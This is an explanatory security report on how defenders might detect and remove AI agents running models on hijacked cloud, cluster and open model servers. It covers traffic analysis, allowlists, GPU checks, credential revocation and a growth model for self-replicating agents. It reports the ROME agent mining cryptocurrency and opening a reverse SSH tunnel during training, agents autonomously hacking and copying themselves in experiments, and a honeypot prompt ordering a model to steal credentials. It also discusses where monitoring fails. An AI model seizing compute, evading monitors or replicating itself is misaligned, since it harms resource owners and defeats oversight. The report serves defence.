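On 12 June 2026, the security company Darktrace detected a miner on a customer's AWS machine, according to KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface*, a repost of Darktrace's own report. The machine appeared to be a gateway through which the customer's programs reached AI models on Amazon Bedrock. Its remote-login service was open to the whole internet, and Darktrace recorded many short connection attempts, which suggested someone was guessing passwords. Darktrace couldn't confirm that any attempt had succeeded.

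The machine then downloaded 3.42 MB from an outside server that appeared to host a mining program. A few minutes later it connected to a known mining pool, and it kept reconnecting. These connections used port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, so any one of them would have looked harmless. SiliconANGLE's *Darktrace finds AI gateway with Amazon Bedrock access hijacked for cryptomining* (2026) explains that they were exposed by their destination, their number and the absence of similar traffic elsewhere. Darktrace alerted the customer, and the machine was soon off.

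Darktrace had no logs from inside the machine. The network records were enough to recognise the theft, but not to establish how the miner had started. The pattern was already well known to defenders. SecurityBuzz's *Cryptomining on AI Gateway Shows Cloud Risks Moving Into AI Stack* quotes Sean Malone of the security company BeyondTrust, who has seen it in cloud intrusions since at least 2018.

Network monitoring may recognise a miner even when its pool isn't on any list. In *CryptoCatch*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the sizes and timing of encrypted packets. A miner sends little data, but it does so persistently and at regular intervals. One of their Monero miners exchanged about 65,000 packets with its pool in nearly 27 hours, or 41 a minute. The classifier achieved an F1-score of 0.99, where 1 would mean no missed miners and no false alarms. The system then contacts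 each suspected pool as a miner would and checks whether it replies as a pool would.

The test was easier than detecting miners on a real network would be. The researchers used roughly equal amounts of mining and normal traffic, and the normal traffic came from a 2017 dataset covering 25 users. Mining traffic is much rarer on most networks, so false alarms would again be a problem. Still, Shi and colleagues had something definite to look for and a pool they could contact to check.

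### Inference on the same machine

A self-hosting agent has no pool to contact, and in the earlier example it produces only about 17 MB of text a day. If that text stays on the machine, it travels over the loopback interface, which carries traffic only within the machine. Canale and Soulis call local models "silent on the network". A firewall at the edge of the network can't look inside the computer for such models, but their detector, which they tested on a Windows workstation, does so with checks such as looking for installed software and downloaded weights.

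Encryption doesn't completely hide the use of a model that runs somewhere else. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) recorded encrypted traffic from 28 hosted models. Each model was asked about the legality of money laundering in 100 different wordings, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. Hosted models usually send an answer in small pieces as they generate it, so the sizes and timing of the packets form a pattern. Using only that pattern, classifiers picked out the money-laundering questions with a score above 98% for 17 of the models. The paper also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, an observer could find 5–20% of those conversations without false alarms for 17 models.

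Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to identify which model was answering. They sent 60 prompts to ten open-weight models, 100 times each, and their classifier was 97.7% accurate. Accuracy was still 92% with twenty models. In a separate test, it fell from 93% to about 70% when they added instructions around the prompts.

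These figures come from favourable conditions. The classifier had examples from every model it might encounter, and the researchers had already divided the traffic into single exchanges. It also never had to distinguish language model traffic from other traffic. Someone looking for stolen compute would have to do that first, picking it out from among backups, video calls and web pages.

A more basic problem is that both studies assume an observer between the user and a remote model. When an agent and its model share a machine, an outside observer has no traffic between them to record. One of Pouryousef and colleagues' experiments came close to self-hosting. Teams of agents used a small Llama model on the researchers' own server, and a classifier could tell which of ten kinds of task a team was doing with up to 90.7% accuracy. But the researchers recorded that traffic from inside the machine,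 on the loopback interface. Only the intruder could do that on a machine the intruder had launched. The administrator of any other machine could do it too, but checking which programs are running would be much simpler.

The research would be more useful against an agent whose model ran on a different machine from the program that carried out its actions. Every prompt and answer would then cross a network, and someone monitoring the route might recognise the pattern. But if both machines belonged to the same victim company, the traffic might never pass the point where the company monitors data leaving its network.

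### Traffic an agent can't avoid

A model can compute without using the network, but an agent needs the network to open websites, log in to other computers or copy itself to them. It may also have to download its weights first.

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up a working copy of an open-weight model on each one. Each copy of the largest model required transferring about 119 GB, and replication took 30 to 60 minutes. In one trial, a smaller model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

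Air and colleagues say that large transfers and network scanning (contacting many addresses or ports to see what responds) make such an agent detectable in principle, but they note that companies working with AI routinely move large models. After a transfer, the new copy needed nothing from outside to keep running. The experiment doesn't show how often monitoring would have caught the agents, because the test machines had no intrusion detection and the researchers told the agents which machine to attack.

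How much each kind of traffic stands out depends on what the machine normally does.

| Traffic | Ordinary web server | AI company's server | Machine with a short approved list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading weights | Very unusual | Routine | Blocked, unless the list includes a site that hosts models |
| Opening websites | Unusual, since the server normally contacts a few fixed services | Common, especially if the company runs its own agents | Blocked, apart from listed sites |
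| Reaching other machines in the network | Unusual, apart from a database and a few others | Common, though scanning would stand out | Blocked only if the list covers internal traffic |
| Sending weights to an outside machine | Very unusual | Less unusual, but the destination may be new | Blocked, unless the list includes a suitable destination |
| Logging in to an outside machine | Unusual | Fairly common among developers | Blocked |

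Suppose an ordinary web server downloads 2 GB of updates and other files a day, and an agent then fetches a 119 GB model:

119 ÷ 2 = about 60 days' worth of downloads

Almost any alert based on volume would go off. But if an AI company's server already loads a model of that size 20 times a day, the agent's download would increase the daily total by only 5%.

Outgoing volume is harder to interpret, because a busy web server may send more than 119 GB to its visitors every day. But the visitors open those connections, and each receives a small share of the data. An agent copying itself would open a connection from the server and send everything to one address. An alert based only on the daily total could miss the transfer, but one based on individual connections probably wouldn't.

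Web browsing is the least distinctive traffic on the list, because many ordinary programs also fetch pages and run commands. Canale and Soulis compared artificial agents with "behavioural twins", programs that did the same things but contacted a service unrelated to AI. Two simple rules based on a machine's programs and connections flagged every twin as an agent. The researchers' own detector flagged none, mainly because it checked whether the remote service was an AI company's. That check wouldn't find a self-hosting agent.

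### What an approved list would stop

An allowlist doesn't need to recognise an agent, so it can work where the detectors fail. Suppose a web server is allowed to contact only the three places it needs: a database, a payment company and an update site. An intruder's agent could still compute on that server, but it couldn't download weights from a public site, browse the web or send a copy of itself to an outside machine. The firewall would also log every refused attempt. Since the server has only ever contacted those three places, a refusal is a strong clue, and refusals should be rare enough for someone to check each one.

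Blocking also acts faster than an alert. Air and colleagues compare their 30 to 60 minutes per copy with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to Mandiant's 2024 report. The agent could make a dozen copies before someone reads an alert the next morning, whereas blocking the connection prevents the transfer.

A list of approved sites stops an agent from downloading model weights only if the sites that host them aren't on the list. An AI company would probably have to approve Hugging Face, where developers publish most open-weight models, and in some of Air and colleagues' runs the agent chose to download the weights from there. A research machine that has to browse the whole web can't have a short list. These are also the machines most likely to have the GPUs an agent needs. Companies can reduce the problem by keeping approved models in an internal store,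 so that one machine downloads them from outside and the GPU machines don't have to.

An intruder may also be able to change the list. The intruder in Google's April 2026 case changed the victim's firewall settings, and one with similar permissions could add a destination or launch a machine whose rules allow all outgoing traffic. A company can make this harder by having all its machines connect through one central firewall that a separate team controls. The change would also leave an entry in the control-plane log, which is worth its own alert because firewall rules on a settled system don't change often.

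### The agent that mined during its training

Network monitoring has already exposed an AI agent that was using computing power without permission. *Let It Flow* (2025), by a team from several Alibaba-affiliated projects, describes how ROME, an agent that writes and runs code, was trained with reinforcement learning. In this method, an agent attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earns a good score. During the training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers.

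The paper names two kinds of alert, one for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining and one for attempts to reach resources on the internal network. The team later established that ROME had diverted GPUs from its own training to mine cryptocurrency.

ROME had also opened a reverse SSH tunnel. SSH is a standard way to log in to another computer, and a reverse tunnel is an outgoing SSH connection through which the computer at the other end can send traffic back in. A firewall that filters only incoming connections doesn't stop it. The mining clearly produced a signal, but the paper reports the tunnel separately and doesn't link it to a particular alert, so it's uncertain whether the tunnel produced one too. The tunnel would have appeared in the firewall's records as an outgoing connection to an unfamiliar address.

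At first the team suspected an outside intruder or a mistake in its egress controls. But the violations recurred across training runs, at irregular times. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training logs, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code, and the logs showed that ROME had started the actions itself. None of its tasks included a request for mining or a tunnel. The paper says elsewhere that the team's system restricts network access for each sandbox, the closed environment in which an agent works, but its account of the incident doesn't explain how the traffic got out.

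Some press reports claim more than the paper supports. Axios' headline, *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), suggests an escape, but the paper describes a connection to an outside machine and doesn't report that the model moved there. In *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Hijacks Cloud GPUs for Secret Crypto Mining*, da Costa writes that the tunnels bypassed Alibaba's security "completely". The paper says only that such a tunnel can defeat filtering of incoming traffic, and Alibaba Cloud's firewall raised the alarm. Da Costa also reports that ROME had worked out that more computing power would improve its performance, but the paper calls the behaviour a side effect of training, and the mining took GPUs away from ROME's own training.

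The behaviour happened during training, but the team noticed it through the firewall and not through its graphs of training progress. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* incorrectly says the behaviour didn't appear in the training stage.

The least reliable account is an opinion column, SC Media's *The ROME Incident*. It dates the alerts to 3–7 March 2026, although the paper had already come out in December, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. The column also claims that ROME used billing accounts and corporate wallets, gave its miner a misleading name and diverted computing power worth tens of thousands of dollars. The paper's account mentions none of this. The column's advice to block agents' SSH connections by default is still sensible and would have stopped the tunnel.

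ROME's inference was authorised, so there was no reason for the firewall to flag it. Both kinds of alert in the paper, for mining and for activity on the internal network, came from ROME's use of the network. An agent that used stolen GPUs only for its own inference and left the internal network alone would have set off neither. The team could trace the alerts to ROME because it had a log of every command the agent ran. The owner of a hijacked machine would have the firewall's alert but probably no such log, and might well conclude, as the team did at first, that the intruder was a person.

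## What if the stolen machine is one that nobody watches closely?

Billing alerts, quotas and many of the providers' own alerts respond when someone creates a new machine, so an intruder who uses one that is already running can avoid most of them. That machine might be a GPU server that a company rents in the cloud, part of a cluster of computers that a university or company owns and its staff share, or a model server that its owner has left open to the internet. In each case, some of the usual defences remain, and the machine's operator has a few others.

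| | Rented GPU server | University or company cluster | Open model server on the owner's premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | Exists, but hardly changes | Electricity only | Electricity only |
| Quota | Exists, but an extra program doesn't count towards it | The cluster's own limits on each user, if it has any | None |
| Provider alert | Mainly from optional monitoring inside the machine | None | None |
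| Network log | Outgoing traffic | Outgoing traffic, if the site records it | Incoming requests too, if the owner records them |
| What else the operator can check | Programs on the GPU, slow responses | Job records, programs on the GPU, power, complaints | Who is sending requests, which models are installed |

### A second program on a rented GPU server

Suppose a company rents a server with one 80 GB GPU, and its customer-service model takes up 30 GB. An intruder gets in through a flaw in the company's software and starts the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, with 10 GB for its cache:

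30 + 35 + 10 = 75 GB

Both models fit in GPU memory, and the cloud provider charges the same as before. But NVIDIA's driver includes a command that lists the programs using each GPU and how much memory each one takes. On this server the list should contain one program, and now it contains two. A short script could run the command every minute and send an alert about any unexpected program, without having to identify it as a language model.

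Sometimes the GPU has no room for a second model. Programs that serve models often reserve most of a GPU's memory when they start, whether or not they need it yet. If the company's program had reserved 72 GB, the intruder's weights wouldn't fit in the remaining 8 GB.

The company's customers might also notice slower answers. At 50 tokens a second, the intruder's 35 GB model would use nearly all the memory bandwidth of an 80 GB A100. If the two models shared the bandwidth equally, customers could wait about twice as long for an answer whenever the agent was generating text. The slowdown would come and go because an agent pauses between steps. The company might well blame the slowdown on heavy demand and rent a bigger server.

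An intruder with administrator rights could tamper with the list of programs, so the list is better evidence when it shows something odd than when it looks normal. A cloud customer usually can't check the list against an independent power reading, because the provider owns the hardware.

Intruders have already added miners to thousands of running servers. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* describes PoeLLM, malware that the telecoms company Lumen has tracked since April 2026. Most of the infected servers appeared to be running vulnerable versions of AI software such as LiteLLM and Ollama. Lumen discovered the campaign through one suspected victim, a company's gateway device. The main thing the first 900 victims had in common was contact with a Russian mining service.

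Lumen could therefore link hundreds of victims from outside, even if none of them had checked their own machines. An agent that only ran its own model would leave no such link. PoeLLM's victims also contacted control servers, whose addresses the malware worked out from a poem on GitHub, and scanned the internet for more machines to infect. An agent might leave some of those links if it spread in a similar way, but not if it stayed on a single server.

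### A cluster with its own records

Users of a cluster normally submit jobs to a scheduler instead of starting programs on the GPU machines directly. The scheduler is a program that keeps a queue, assigns GPUs to each job and stops the job when its time is up. It also records who ran each job, on which machines and for how long. It does much of what the control plane does for a cloud account.

Many clusters also give each user or project an allocation of GPU-hours. Suppose an agent steals the password of a student who has 1,000 GPU-hours left, and runs its model continuously on one GPU:

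1,000 ÷ 24 = about 42 days

The larger model needs eight GPUs:

1,000 ÷ (8 × 24) = about 5 days

The allocation is stricter than a cloud quota, which has no time limit. When it ran out, the student's own jobs would no longer start, and the student would presumably complain, unless they had graduated and nobody had closed the account.

Other rules get in an agent's way without anyone suspecting it. If the cluster stops every job after 24 hours, the agent has to submit another one and wait in the queue with everyone else. If each user gets 100 GB of disk space, the account has room for the smaller model's 35 GB of weights but not for the larger model's 525 GB. (Some clusters keep shared copies of popular open-weight models, which would save the agent the space and the download.)

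None of this identifies the agent's job as unauthorised, since it runs under a real student's name and many students run language models. The scheduler's records are more useful against a program that runs outside the queue. Suppose the scheduler has assigned 150 of a cluster's GPUs, but 151 are running programs. The operator can find the program that has no job by comparing the programs on each GPU with the scheduler's records. The scheduler in effect keeps the list of machines and owners that a cloud customer would have to keep by hand.

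The comparison will produce some false alarms, because crashed jobs sometimes leave programs running and administrators run tests. It will also miss a program added to a GPU that is reserved for a legitimate job. Still, it takes few resources to run and doesn't depend on what the program does.

Electricity is a weaker clue, at least on the bill. Suppose the larger model adds 2 kW to a server's power use, and the university pays $0.15 per kilowatt-hour:

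2 kW × 720 hours × $0.15 = $216 a month

Renting the $30-an-hour machine for the same 720 hours would cost $21,600, which is 100 times the $216 spent on electricity. The electricity bill probably covers a whole building, so nobody would notice the increase.

Power readings from individual servers are much better. Data-centre servers usually have a separate controller that reports power and temperature without relying on the main operating system, so an intruder who controls only the operating system can't easily change the readings. If the scheduler lists a server as idle but it draws 2 kW more than the idle servers beside it, the operator should find out why. Temperature readings provide much the same information, but a little later and less precisely. Neither reading would reveal much on a server that researchers keep busy day and night.

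A laboratory workstation may have no scheduler, allocation or power log. Only an owner who is in the room might hear the fans running when they should be quiet.

Unauthorised AI workloads may also be easier to overlook at research organisations because they already use so much computing power, according to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026). The three weeks that went unnoticed at METR are consistent with this. Ticong recommends tracing any unexplained GPU use to an approved project and user, and treating it as a possible break-in even if it first looks like a cost problem.

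### What Google reported about UNC6508

Ticong's advice follows from the closest known human precedent for a self-hosting agent. In September 2026, Google reported that UNC6508, an espionage group it links to China, was suspected of running open-weight models inside hijacked cloud environments. People controlled the models, but if Google is right, the group used stolen computing power directly for inference, so there was no cryptocurrency to sell and no company's model service handling its prompts.

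Press accounts differ on how certain this is. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes the group as suspected of breaking into cloud environments to set up a model there. According to SiliconANGLE, Google observed "suspected activity" of this kind. Techzine's *Google* states as fact that the group runs models on compromised infrastructure.

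Google observed activity that it interprets as the deployment of open-weight models in victims' clouds. It suspects UNC6508 is responsible, but neither the deployment nor UNC6508's role is confirmed. Morris reports in *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* that China's embassy rejected the hacking allegations.

None of these accounts reports how or when Google found the activity, or how long the models had been running. SiliconANGLE says the report covers activity that Google tracked in the second quarter of 2026, but that doesn't establish when the theft began. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the report as a whole draws on incident investigations, the tracking of known groups and Google's own platform defences. The discovery could have come from any of these. If Google was already following the group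 for other reasons, the case is weak evidence of whether a victim would have noticed the models.

The accounts also don't report whether the group launched new machines or added its models to existing ones. Adding them to existing machines would have been harder to detect. Ticong notes that because the models ran locally, detection depended more on the victims' own cloud security.

UNC6508 has stayed hidden for long periods in earlier intrusions that involved a different kind of theft. *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor* (Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair, 2026) describes one at a North American medical research institution. In September 2023 the group broke into a server running REDCap, software that researchers use for databases and surveys. Three months later it installed malware that recorded users' passwords for more than a year. It then used stolen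 passwords to enter an administrator's account and create a rule that secretly forwarded emails on subjects such as military strategy and medical research. Google observed activity there until November 2025, about 26 months after the break-in.

Whitsell and colleagues don't describe the group running any AI models. Recording passwords and forwarding emails take hardly any computing power, so the group could do both for months without slowing anything down. Running a large language model takes far more. The earlier intrusions show that a skilled intruder can keep access to a research network for over a year, but a model might be noticed much sooner, especially if researchers were waiting for the same GPU.

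### Model servers open to the internet

Ollama has no password by default, but it normally isn't reachable from the internet. Some owners change that setting without adding a login, which lets anyone who finds the server use the model.

The estimate of roughly 175,000 exposed servers, in more than 130 countries, comes from "independent researchers". Clark's article, published on 17 June 2026, doesn't name them or say when they made the count. He says a Cisco survey, which used a search engine for internet-connected devices, supports the figure. The estimate doesn't show how many of the servers have enough GPU memory for a large model, or how many of them intruders have used.

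The attack tool that Sysdig recorded on 12 June used the exposed server for about eight and a half hours. Two days later it used the server again, in three sessions totalling about six and a half hours. It requested at least seven models by name, including three commercial ones that Ollama doesn't offer. Clark concludes that the developer had pointed an existing tool at a free server instead of a paid service. All the tool's targets were practice systems on private networks, and Clark says the developer's intentions are unclear.

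In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured instructions for a more aggressive agent using a honeypot, a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. According to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, the operators' prompt told the model to find new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install cryptocurrency miners. The model could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. A day later, a request from another address asked the model to decode a script for installing a miner. The honeypot recorded both requests but didn't carry them out.

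These operators wanted cryptocurrency as well as free inference, so their plan would have left a financial trail if it had worked.

Symantec's honeypot also logged more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, or only a handful per address on average. Most of the requests came from people or programs looking for model servers, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed configuration files. The owner of a real open server would have to pick out serious use from this background, but a tool that sends the model hundreds of requests per attack should be fairly easy to see in a log.

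In both cases the intruder wanted to use the victim's model, whereas a self-hosting agent would bring its own. Use of the victim's model is harder to spot on the GPU, because the only program running there is the owner's usual server and nobody has downloaded new weights. But every request arrives over the network with its full prompt, so the owner can record the prompt and who sent it. The owner can also end the abuse quickly by closing the server to the internet or requiring a login. A self-hosting agent already inside the machine could keep generating text after either change.

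Google found scripts for installing thieves' own models on exposed Ollama servers, which comes closer to self-hosting. The list of programs using the GPU would still show only Ollama. However, Ollama can list the models stored on the machine, and an owner who saw one they hadn't installed would have reason to worry.

All these checks work only if the machine's owner is paying attention. An organisation can make up for inattentive owners by scanning its own network addresses for open model servers, as Clark recommends. A university's security team could find a forgotten server in a chemistry laboratory this way, even if the person who set it up had left years ago.

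### Why known cases can't give a detection rate

Several AI-run attacks became public in 2026 because the attackers were careless. Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom* describes an agent that attacked a telecoms provider and 13 organisations hosted on its systems. The security company Malbear Labs discovered the attack when a routine search for folders left open on the internet turned up the attacker's working folder, which held more than 70 session transcripts.

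Security software blocked some of the agent's attempts, and the agent switched to other methods. There were signs to follow up, but the attack went on for more than two weeks.

Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google also found another tool on a server that its operator had left exposed. The tool was built to find and exploit software flaws automatically, and it was connected to several AI models, some of them local. Help Net Security's September article describes a third exposed server, which was managing more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets.

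This method would not have found an operator who had locked these servers. Honeypots attract only intruders who look for open servers and don't recognise the decoy. ROME's developers noticed its activity partly because it mined cryptocurrency, which a firewall could detect.

Google says the attack tools it has seen so far "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. It expects later tools to be stealthier. Such tools may already exist, but Google would be less likely to have seen them.

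Suppose investigators have found ten intruders running their own models on stolen machines. That is 83% of the intruders if there were 12 in total, but 1% if there were 1,000. The ten published reports could be the same in either case, so we can't calculate the detection rate from them without knowing how many intruders were missed.

Published dwell times have the same problem. Mandiant's median of 10 days, which Air and colleagues used for comparison, covers only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered. AI CERTs, a training company, gives a global median of 11 days for 2024, apparently from Mandiant's next annual report. Both figures cover many kinds of intrusion, so they don't show how long a miner, let alone a language model, typically lasts on a research cluster.

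Imagine 100 intruders, of whom defenders eventually find 60, with a median of 11 days. Half of the 60 were found within 11 days:

60 ÷ 2 = 30 intruders

So defenders caught only 30% of intruders within 11 days, even though the published median might suggest 50%. The median leaves out the 40 intruders who were never caught, however long they stay.

An organisation can get a better estimate by testing itself. With management's permission, a small team could start a model on the organisation's servers without telling the staff who monitor them, then record whether and how quickly the staff notice. If they noticed 15 of 20 tests, the estimated detection rate would be 75%, although with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 90%. The result would apply only to that organisation and to intruders who behaved like its testers.

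## Does revoking credentials end it, or does it move elsewhere?

If somebody notices the agent, the account's owner would probably start removing it by disabling the stolen key. That stops the intruder from using the key again, but it doesn't stop a model that is already running, and the agent may have copies in other people's accounts.

### From the stolen key to the last machine

The owner first has to work out which credential the intruder used. The best place to look is the control-plane log, which records who launched each machine. Google Cloud tells customers to search this log for everything done with the stolen identity, including anything done by using it to impersonate another account.

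Next, the owner disables the key. The owner's programs may depend on it too, so Google usually advises creating a new key, giving it to every program that needs it and only then revoking the old one. This avoids an outage, but the intruder may keep access while the owner is replacing the key.

Disabling a key can leave sessions open, because programs often use the key to get a temporary token that works without it. On Google Cloud, a service account's token lasts up to 60 minutes by default, or up to 12 hours if the customer has allowed it, and nobody can revoke the token itself. To block it sooner, the owner can disable or delete the service account, but this also cuts off every legitimate program that uses the account. A less drastic option is a policy that denies the account access to sensitive functions.

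The owner then has to look for accounts and keys that the intruder created. In the November 2025 intrusion that Brucato and Clark investigated, the intruder moved through 19 AWS identities, so revoking one key would have left others available. The search should include SSH login keys, since METR's attacker added one to the researcher's machine.

Finally, the owner stops the machines. Google advises deleting unauthorised ones immediately, or isolating them if investigators want to examine them. If the owner did this before revoking the credentials, the intruder could launch replacements. In the AWS mining campaign, termination protection could have delayed deleting the machines.

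| Step | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Find the key | Nothing yet | Everything |
| Disable it | New logins with that key | Live sessions, the intruder's other accounts, running machines |
| End live sessions | Requests with existing tokens | The intruder's other accounts, running machines |
| Remove the intruder's accounts and keys | Other ways back into the account | Running machines |
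| Stop the machines | Inference on those machines | Copies elsewhere |

METR also copied the disk of the hacked machine for investigators, and wiped the researcher's laptop in case the intruder had reached that too.

### Why the model keeps running

A cloud provider checks a credential when someone sends a request to the control plane, such as one to launch a machine. Once the machine is running, its inference server reads the model's weights from its own GPU memory and doesn't need the stolen key again, so revoking the key doesn't stop it.

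If the owner only disabled the key, the agent from the earlier examples could generate another 4.3 million tokens over the next 24 hours, and the machine would add another $720 to the bill.

Stolen access to a hosted model is different, because each request has to include a valid credential. When the owner revokes that credential, the thief's next request fails.

Losing the key would still restrict a self-hosting agent. Without another credential, it couldn't launch more machines in that account, request a higher quota or change the firewall. But a cloud machine can have its own identity. Google notes that programs running on its machines can fetch service-account tokens from the provider. A machine the owner overlooks may therefore give the agent fresh tokens as well as a GPU, depending on the machine's permissions.

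If the intruder added a process to one of the company's machines, there may be no cloud credential to revoke. If they got in through a flaw in the company's software, the company has to remove the program and fix the flaw. Deleting the machine is less convenient here because the company needs it, and a partial clean-up might miss something the intruder left behind. Rebuilding the machine from a clean copy is safer, provided the copy doesn't have the same flaw.

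### What providers do about leaked keys

Programmers sometimes publish keys by accident, usually in code they upload to GitHub. AWS and Google look for these leaks and respond automatically, but in different ways.

AWS restricts the key without disabling it completely. It attaches a quarantine policy, opens a support case and notifies the customer by email and in its health dashboard. The current policy, which AWS last edited in March 2026, blocks many actions, including launching or restarting virtual machines, creating users or access keys, and calling models on Bedrock. AWS says it does this "while not impacting the existing resources", which include any inference server the intruder has already launched.

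AWS expanded its key quarantine policy in 2024 in response to attacks, but the policy still restricts only a limited set of actions, according to Clark's *AWS Launches Improvements for Key Quarantine Policy* (2024).

Google goes further by disabling service-account keys that it finds in public, which it has done by default since 16 June 2024 (Liu and Martucci, 2024, *Automatically disabling leaked service account keys*). Customers who worry that this will interrupt their services can opt out. Google still warns them about leaked keys, and may disable a key anyway if someone uses it in a way that harms Google Cloud.

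Google had good reason to stop relying on warnings. Google Cloud's *Want your cloud to be more secure?*, drawing on a report from early 2023, reports that project owners took no corrective action in 42% of leaked-key incidents after Google tried to contact them. A default that works even if nobody reads the email should protect many of those customers.

Disabling a key doesn't shut down machines already launched with it, so neither provider's response completes the sequence. Both responses also depend on finding the key in public. If an agent took a credential from a machine it had broken into, the key wouldn't be on GitHub.

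### Seconds between a leak and its first use

In Xebia's *What happens when you leak AWS credentials*, a tester deliberately uploaded an AWS key to GitHub and recorded what happened.

| Time after the leak | Event |
|---|---|
| 67 seconds | AWS attached its quarantine policy |
| 80 seconds | Someone used the key to look around the account |
| 116 seconds | The warning email arrived |

AWS acted 13 seconds before the stranger first used the key. The email came 36 seconds after that use, so even someone who responded instantly would have been too late to prevent it. If the key had been able to launch machines, those 13 seconds might have determined whether the owner had to find a running machine or only replace the key.

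Exposed keys were also found within minutes in other tests. In Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute*, an older experiment, the exposed key had full control over virtual machines. Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) tested a slightly different mistake, making a private code repository public. Codatus put AWS keys in 75 repositories and made each one public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. The keys went unnoticed for about six minutes, longer than in the other tests, perhaps because the programs that look for keys mostly check new uploads.

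The first person to use a leaked key may not be a thief, because security companies and researchers test leaked keys too. SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes security research, also posted AWS keys on GitHub, and alerts began within minutes. Almost all the attempts to use the keys came from one company. So these experiments measure how quickly anyone notices a key, and the first criminal may take longer. But Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, did find a thief who monitored GitHub for AWS keys and used them to mine cryptocurrency.

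An automatic response can therefore act before the attacker does, but a manual one almost never will. If a key leaks somewhere the provider doesn't look, there may be no automatic response.

### Outages at a resale service

Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of 2 November 2026 contains evidence that revocation hurts thieves and that some of them prepare for it. Jet Night, one of the resale services it describes, announced several outages to its subscribers. According to Help Net Security, these probably happened because victims had discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys.

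Google is inferring this from the timing or nature of the outages, or from evidence the press accounts don't describe, so the link is probable at best. It is still useful because evidence of how revocation affects the thief is rare. But the service had several outages, so it must have recovered between them. Presumably its suppliers found more keys, in which case each victim got rid of the thief but the theft continued at someone else's expense.

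Other intruders in the report had created extra accounts in their victims' clouds so that they could get back in. TechRadar quotes Google on a group that tried to create more keys as soon as it had the first ones. Revoking only the original key in these cases would have left the intruder with access.

A self-hosting agent would be less vulnerable to revocation than Jet Night. The resale service needs a working key for every request, while the agent needs one only to get or change machines. But Jet Night can replace a lost key with any other key that reaches a similar model. An agent that loses a machine needs another one with enough GPU memory, and has to get its weights there.

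### What one removal achieves

Whether removing a machine makes much difference depends on how quickly the agent can replace it. Suppose intruders seize λ machines a day and keep each one for T days on average. The number they hold at any time is then about:

λ × T

If attackers hijack two cloud accounts a day and keep each for 21 days, they hold about 42 at a time. An owner who removes them from one account leaves them with 41, and they replace it in half a day. If every owner found and removed them in four days, the attackers would hold only about eight. Faster detection by all owners therefore helps much more than a single removal.

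That calculation assumes that intruders seize machines at a fixed rate, however many they already hold. If each running copy of an agent can seize machines for further copies, the rate depends on the number of copies. Suppose each copy needs one machine and seizes r new machines a day. During its lifetime it seizes:

r × T

If rT is less than 1, each copy produces fewer than one replacement, and the population shrinks. If it is greater than 1, the population grows. Take r as 0.2, or one new machine every five days:

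0.2 × 4 days = 0.8, so the population declines

0.2 × 21 days = 4.2, so the population grows

If each machine has the same chance of removal every day, 100 copies would fall to about 22 after 30 days in the first case and grow to about 9,700 in the second. The number of copies grows only if the dwell time is longer than five days.

These rates are only illustrative. The 21 days is how long the attacker in METR's incident kept a stolen key, not a machine. The four days is a value chosen to fall below the dividing line. Nobody has measured r outside a laboratory. Air and colleagues' agents needed 30 to 60 minutes per copy on deliberately vulnerable machines, which would be 24 to 48 copies a day. At 24 a day, owners would have to remove each copy within an hour on average to stop the growth.

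Early removals matter more than the averages suggest, because removing the only copy ends the problem. A single copy with an rT of 4.2 might lose its machine before it seizes another, and under the same assumptions, the chance that its whole line dies out is 1 ÷ 4.2, or about 24%. With five separate copies, the chance that all five lines die out is less than one in a thousand. By the time there are fifty copies, removing one hardly affects the problem.

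The average dwell time can also hide a problem. Suppose owners find nine out of ten machines within two days, but the tenth is one that nobody checks, and lasts 60 days:

(0.9 × 2) + (0.1 × 60) = 7.8 days

0.2 × 7.8 = 1.56

The population grows even though most owners respond quickly, because a few neglected machines account for most of its running time. A stay of sixty days isn't extreme, since UNC6508 remained in one research institution for about 26 months, though no one has reported that it ran a model there.

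The model leaves out several things that would slow the growth:

- There is a limited supply of machines that have enough GPU memory and that an agent can break into. If finding new ones got harder in proportion to how many it had used up, growth at an rT of 4.2 would stop once about three-quarters of them were gone.
- Defenders learn. After the first few cases, they may fix the flaw that the agent used or write a signature for its scripts, which lowers both r and T.
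- Faster spreading is easier to notice. An agent that scans for victims all day has a higher r, but probably a lower T.

It also leaves out ways in which the agent could improve. An agent might learn from failed attempts, or several copies might work together.

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) examine what happens when copies cooperate. Their growth condition for agents that work alone is rT > 1 in different symbols. For agents that pool their work, Crawley and Tanaka assume that the chance of a successful break-in rises with the number of agents, so there is a critical population size below which the group shrinks and above which it grows.

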